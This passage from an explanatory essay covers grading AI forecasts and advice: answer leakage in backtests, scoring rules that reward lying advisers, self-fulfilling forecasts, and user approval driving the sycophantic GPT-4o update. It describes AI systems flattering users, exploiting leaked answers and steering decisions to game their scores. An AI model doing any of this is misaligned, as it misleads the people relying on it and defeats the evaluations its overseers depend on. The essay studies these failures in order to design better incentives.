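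Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. If a system scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and perfectly predicts the 10% that reveal their answers, its overall score improves to 0.18. That improvement is larger than the difference between o1 and the model that Turtel and colleagues trained.

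Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions originally due to close by then. Afifi and colleagues set each forecast date 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. If they counted back from the actual resolution, any deadline more than 90 days after the forecast date would reveal that the question had resolved early. Training could unintentionally teach a model to use this clue.

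Questions written from old news articles have a different flaw. News articles mostly cover things that happened, so a very specific question can suggest its own answer. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask beforehand unless they knew something. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset was too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective.

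They also trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's multiple-choice questions without giving it any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a model of the same kind got only 55% and 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sometimes the question contains the answer. Chandak and colleagues found such leaks in over 40% of the questions they had selected, although they had told the question-writing model to avoid them. Training on unfiltered questions made their forecasting model's predictions worse, perhaps because the model learned to look for the answer in the text. A model that does this will score well in a backtest whose questions also contain their answers, but do badly on real forecasts.

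### Search engines and training data from the future

A system that searches the web during a backtest should see only information from before the forecast date, but search engines don't reliably exclude later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization, limiting results to before October 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. Someone had evidently updated the page without changing its date.

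Even genuinely old pages can leak information about later events, because today's search engine determines which ones appear. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Paleka and colleagues give several such examples but don't measure how common these leaks are.

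Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and lines dated after the forecast date, and had another language model check what remained. But these filters can't correct the order in which a search engine ranks old pages. Chandak and colleagues used monthly archives of news articles instead of a search engine, stopping a month before each question's resolution date. They still used a modern language model to pick the most relevant passages, so some knowledge of later events could have influenced the choice.

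The outcome may also be in a model's training data. Companies publish a cutoff date for that data, but they intend it as a guide for users, not a guarantee. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. This doesn't prove that its training data went past October, because newspapers that month had discussed a possible November meeting and the model could have guessed the day.

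Newer models provide stronger evidence. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gave two GPT-6 models only the question, parent event and end date of each Polymarket market. Both reported knowing the outcome of most markets in the test period, and they were right in 97.9% and 98.8% of those cases. Some outcomes may have been easy to guess, but a backtest on these markets would largely measure the models' memory.

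The safest limit for a backtest is the model's release date, provided the company hasn't since added newer facts to the model's standing instructions. This leaves less and less time for backtests, because companies now release models more often and train them on more recent data.

Training on past events can also leak answers, since a model that learns who won an election can more easily answer an earlier question about the primaries. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed their model each question once, in order of date, and report that repeating questions led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on each question five times, found no notable difference between chronological and random order, and still improved its forecasts of later events. Overfitting may be less likely with their open-ended questions, because a model can learn more from each answer than from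 a yes or no.

### What live questions fix

If forecasters must answer before the event, articles can't leak the outcome, training data can't contain it, and the organizer can't select questions by how they turned out. Tournaments such as FutureEval and ForecastBench work this way. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the same idea to training by having a model research open questions and rewarding it once they resolve.

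Even with live questions, a system can reuse market prices, and an outcome can still be recorded wrongly. A developer can also enter ten versions and advertise the luckiest, unless the organizer makes each team name its main entry in advance.

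## Can advice be graded the way forecasts are?

Anyone can check a forecast of a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday against that day's weather. Advice is harder to grade because when an adviser persuades a company to choose one plan over another, nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. An adviser can take advantage of this even if the company uses a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a company's adviser correctly believes that plan A has a 55% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance. The company asks for both probabilities, carries out the plan with the higher reported probability and gives the adviser a Brier score for that plan only.

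| What the adviser says | Plan chosen | Actual chance of success | Adviser's expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 55%, B 10% | A | 55% | 0.2475 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The lie improves the adviser's expected score and eliminates most of the company's chance of success. Nobody will detect the lie, because the adviser was honest about B and the company never tries A.

A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. An adviser scored this way therefore does best when clients choose plans with predictable results, including predictable failures. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the client always picks the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically can guarantee honest advice from a single adviser (explained in Hudson 2024, *Joint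 Scoring Rules*).

Scoring advisers on how much they improve an earlier forecast creates a different temptation. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The latest forecasts give solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33%. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment by her estimate, and she can expect to improve the solar forecast's Brier score by 0.11.

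Some advice avoids these problems because the client can see the outcome whatever she does. A person who leaves her umbrella at home still finds out whether it rained. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that in such cases a client can score a recommendation by the value it would have produced, even if she ignored it. Stock recommendations mostly work this way, since the share price is public whether or not an investor buys.

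### Trying the other plan occasionally

To fix this, Chen and colleagues give every plan some chance of being chosen and divide the adviser's score by the chosen plan's chance. Suppose the company follows the better-looking plan 95% of the time and tries the other 5% of the time. The adviser's score is then multiplied by 20 when the company chooses the less likely plan, and by about 1.05 when it chooses the other.

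With these weights, the adviser's expected loss is the sum of her expected losses on both plans, whichever one she steers the company towards. If she reports honestly, the total is 0.2475 + 0.09 = 0.3375. If she instead puts A at 5%, the total rises to 0.5875, because the company might try A and expose the error.

Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be graded, and those less likely to be chosen count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

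To keep the adviser honest, the company must sometimes choose the worse plan, which lowers its chance of success from 55% to 52.75%. The scores also become very noisy. An honest adviser who gave B a 10% chance would get a loss of 16.2 if the company tried B and it succeeded. The noise increases if the company chooses the worse plan less often. A company can test two page designs on its website this way, but a surgeon can't perform a harmful operation on a random 5% of patients.

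### Paying the adviser a share of the result

The company could instead pay the adviser based on the result. If success is worth $1 million and she gets 1% of it, she expects $5,500 from recommending A and $1,000 from recommending B. This gives her the same goal as the company, and the company never has to choose a plan at random.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how to learn the adviser's probability as well, by selling her shares at rising prices. Suppose she recommends a plan and can then buy up to 100 shares, each of which pays $100 if the plan succeeds. The first share costs $1, the second $2, and so on. If she recommends A, which she gives a 55% chance of success, each share is worth $55 to her. She therefore stops at about 55 shares, which reveals her probability, and expects a profit of $1,485. If she recommends B, which she gives a 10% chance, she buys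 about ten shares and expects a profit of only $45.

With many small tickets, this scheme creates the same incentives as the reward with a Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used to train a language model. Their model also had to choose an answer and say how likely it was to be right.

The scheme reveals the full forecast only when a plan has two possible outcomes, success or failure. If there are more, it reveals the plan's average value but not its risk. An adviser would buy the same number of shares in a plan certain to earn $500,000 as in one with an even chance of earning $1 million or nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit is unavoidable. Rewarding the adviser for getting anything else about the outcomes right would give her a reason to recommend predictable plans again.

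The client also has to put a value on every outcome in advance, which is harder for a medical treatment than for an investment. The payments are a poor basis for ranking advisers, since an adviser to a thriving company will earn more than an equally good adviser to a failing one.

The adviser may also already have a stake in the decision, like a bank that recommends shares it is helping to sell. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with this by adding payments that make up for what the adviser loses when the client chooses something else. To set these payments, the client needs to know what the adviser stands to gain.

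### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules normally come with the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After publication, the actual chance of a run is

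p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table applies the Brier score to this formula.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run on the bank are all honest, because each is correct once readers have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, although the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 10% and fail if it is 90%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which is inaccurate and makes a run very likely.

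The problem in the bank example is general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. The errors can be large even when the forecast has little influence on the event. If raising the forecast by 10 points raises the event's chance by only 2, the forecast with the best expected Brier score can be 10 points away from the actual chance.

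For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring report as close to honest as the organizer likes, provided the organizer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the penalties become uneven. In the same example, the kind of rule used in the proof, if set to keep the error below one point, would penalize a given misreport about 22,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. A forecaster would have little reason to be careful about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a version of this problem, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

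They suggest changing how the AI learns instead. It could treat the current chance of a run as fixed, correct its forecast to match, and repeat this after readers react. In the bank example, it would settle at 10% if its first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above. Both forecasts are honest, and the AI isn't choosing between them to improve its score, but the chance of a run still depends on its first forecast.

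### Making advisers compete

Hudson's solution starts by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. A regulator could ask how likely a bank run is if the government guarantees deposits, and how likely it is if it doesn't. Each question specifies the response, so a forecast can't change the outcome by changing the response. But the regulator then has to choose between the responses, so a single adviser has the same reason to lie as in the example with plans A and B.

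Hudson therefore uses at least two advisers and scores each one relative to the others on the plan that the client chooses. The client believes the most favorable forecast for each plan. Suppose two advisers both know that A has a 55% chance and B a 10% chance:

- If both are honest, the client chooses A and they tie.
- If one says 5% for A, the client still chooses A, and the liar's expected Brier score is 0.25 worse than the other's.
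- If both say 5% for A, the client chooses B and they tie, but either could have gained 0.25 by being honest about A.
- If one says 90% for B, the client chooses B and the liar does worse by 0.64.

An easy-to-predict plan no longer helps an adviser, because it helps the rival just as much. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no adviser can gain by changing only its own), the client chooses the best plan and all advisers are honest about it. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, meaning one adviser's gain is always another's loss. Forecasts for the rejected plans can still be somewhat wrong.

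The proof assumes that all the advisers know the same things. Two honest advisers might both give wind a 40% chance but disagree about solar, with one mistakenly saying 67% and the better-informed one saying 33%. The client would then believe the higher figure and choose solar, the worse option.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions. The training let models learn from their influence on the decision. A model trained without competition learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. It became more accurate about the actions that were chosen and less accurate about the others. Competing models became more accurate about both chosen and unchosen actions, and the simulated client got better results. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The problems were small and artificial, so the results don't show how well the method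 would work with advice about a business or an illness.

### When users grade the advice

Most people who ask an AI system for advice never report what happened next. Users can tell developers whether they liked the answer, much as fund managers vote for their favorite stock analysts.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behavior.

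Automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. It had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, began withdrawing the update three days later, and has since called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

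This case shows that approval can miss a serious fault, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. They tested its accuracy on neutral questions, then on a different set in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer.

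| Instructions | Right answers, neutral questions | Right answers, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticize gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the version that put accuracy first averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Ratings of the two flattering versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one. A developer relying on ratings like these would have rejected the version that best resisted pressure and had little warning about the one that nearly always gave in.

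But the participants discussed questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and didn't rate the answers in the table. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of users' judgment. In its experiment, 1,500 people made decisions, such as how to invest or give to charity, with no AI, an ordinary AI assistant or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial view, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Users found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less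 willing to use it again.

The ordinary assistant also helped, despite its bias. On tasks with a right answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no AI. It also brought the choices of people with opposite initial views closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had expected it to push those choices apart.

The two studies are compatible. Neither found that users preferred an assistant that flatters more than an ordinary one does, and only Naveed and Fain tested one designed to flatter less. User approval might therefore stop developers from making assistants much more sycophantic, but also discourage them from making assistants more independent.

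Evidence from real conversations is also worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude and found that they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to "disempower" people in ways they would regret. The paper notes that this could reflect the weakness of short-term ratings or a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Asking users again months later would help to distinguish these explanations, although people who followed bad advice and got lucky might still approve of it.

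### Reliability scores for public figures

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would grade public statements without relying on approval. Forethought is a research organization, and one of its proposals is a browser tool that shows how reliable a politician, pundit or company has been on each topic. The tool would work like this:

1. Collect the person's past public statements.
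2. Pick out specific claims, record their dates and sort them into types, such as factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did.
4. Combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, and let readers inspect the method.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It considers the tool more or less feasible with 2025 technology and expects lawsuits, public distrust and lack of interest to be bigger obstacles.

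When a claim is vague, the tool estimates its score by averaging over the plausible interpretations. Suppose a pundit warns of "a serious risk of recession", and the tool gives weights of 25%, 50% and 25% to interpretations of 20%, 40% and 60%. If no recession comes, the average Brier loss is 0.18. A pundit who had said 40% would get 0.16. The difference of 0.02 is the variance of the interpretations, and it would be the same if the recession came.

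Vagueness would therefore always worsen the Brier score, which is useful. But 0.02 is a small penalty for being able to claim success either way. The result also depends on the weights the language model chooses, so a pundit could reasonably complain that she meant something else.

Reliability scores can also encourage dull predictions, since someone who only predicts that the sun will rise will have an almost perfect record. Forethought suggests separately measuring who makes interesting claims, and ranking people on novelty and trustworthiness together. But points for novelty could bring back the reward for bold, wrong predictions that the scores were meant to remove.

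Comparing each prediction with the consensus at the time would be safer. If the consensus is 99% and the event happens, even a perfect forecast improves on it by only 0.0001. A pundit who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance when the consensus is 40% can expect to gain 0.09 by saying so. As with Metaculus' Peer score, exaggerating would not improve her expected average score. However, many public claims have no recorded consensus.

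Forethought would also track who deletes old statements. A dated archive matters more, though it would miss statements deleted before anyone archived them. Counting every deletion could punish people who take down an error and publish a correction, so the tool should treat open corrections differently.

For controversial topics, Forethought suggests letting readers choose which sources to trust, or marking the claim as disputed. Letting readers choose may make the tool acceptable to more people, but the same politician could then look reliable to one reader and dishonest to another.

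Advice is harder to fit into this system because a statement like "The central bank should cut rates now" isn't a factual claim, a prediction or a promise. The tool could score a forecast of what would follow a rate cut, but only if the bank makes the cut.

### Testing whether an AI system is candid

Forethought also proposes published tests of AI systems, with rankings that journalists and users could consult. Calibration is the easiest quality to test, because a proper score can measure it on questions with known answers. Other tests would look for bias by changing one detail in a prompt. For example, a tester could describe the same safety failure twice, once at the company that made the AI and once at a competitor, and compare the system's judgments. A tester could check for sycophancy in the same way, by changing the opinion the user expresses.

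A single score for candor could hide important differences. In Naveed and Fain's tests, both flattering versions affirmed the user in about 94% of responses. But when the researchers presented the same personal conflict from each side, the version told to put agreement first took the user's side both times in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the gentler one.

Developers can also train a system to pass a known test without making it more candid elsewhere. Forethought suggests varying the tests to make this harder. Even then, a system that behaves well on a test may not give good advice. In the Good Judgment Project, grading forecasters on how well they reasoned produced less accurate forecasts than grading them on results.

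An AI system in what Forethought calls "pedantic mode" would try to avoid any statement that a careful reader could take to mean something false. A tester would list everything such a reader might conclude from an answer and check whether each conclusion is true. This would catch many half-truths, but an adviser can also mislead by leaving out a distinction that matters.

Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give an example in which a company must decide whether to replace its old software.

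| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, with an average value of 7.60 compared with 7.45. Suppose the adviser combines minor and major failures and says that the chance of failure is 30% with the old software and 25% with the new. If the company assumes that the two kinds of failure are equally likely, it values the old software at 7.10 and the new at 7.83, and wrongly chooses the new software even though both probabilities are correct.

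Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single adviser include all the distinctions that matter and leave out the rest. Their solution is to reward a second adviser for finding a distinction the first one missed. The scheme rewards the first adviser for a simpler list of outcomes, but penalizes it heavily if the second can split an outcome in a way that changes the client's decision. In this example, the second adviser would earn the reward by separating minor from major failures. As in Hudson's earlier work, the proof for two advisers assumes that both have the same information.

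### Spending a good reputation

A forecaster could also build a good record and then use it to make people believe one important lie. Suppose her average Brier score is 0.100 over 200 questions. She then gives a 95% chance to an event that she knows has almost no chance, and it doesn't happen. Her average worsens only to 0.104, although the lie may have influenced a war or an election.

A tracker could give important claims more weight, but it would have to decide which ones those were before the outcome was known. Even a heavy penalty deters only forecasters who will still need their reputation afterwards. Publishing track records gives forecasters more to lose by lying, but it also means that a lie from one of the top-rated forecasters could mislead more people. The risk is greatest when many people rely on the same few highly rated sources.

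A good record can also go out of date. A developer can change an AI system without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so users may trust the new version because of the old one's answers. Trackers would need to keep a separate record for each version, and a new version would start with no record.

The lie may not damage the adviser's record. If the trusted forecaster is the adviser who gave plan A a 5% chance, the company chooses plan B and scores her only on plan B. Her expected loss is 0.09, lower than her average of 0.100, so the lie would probably make her look slightly more reliable. To catch it, the company needs evidence about plan A from another source, such as a small trial or a second adviser who gains by exposing the first.
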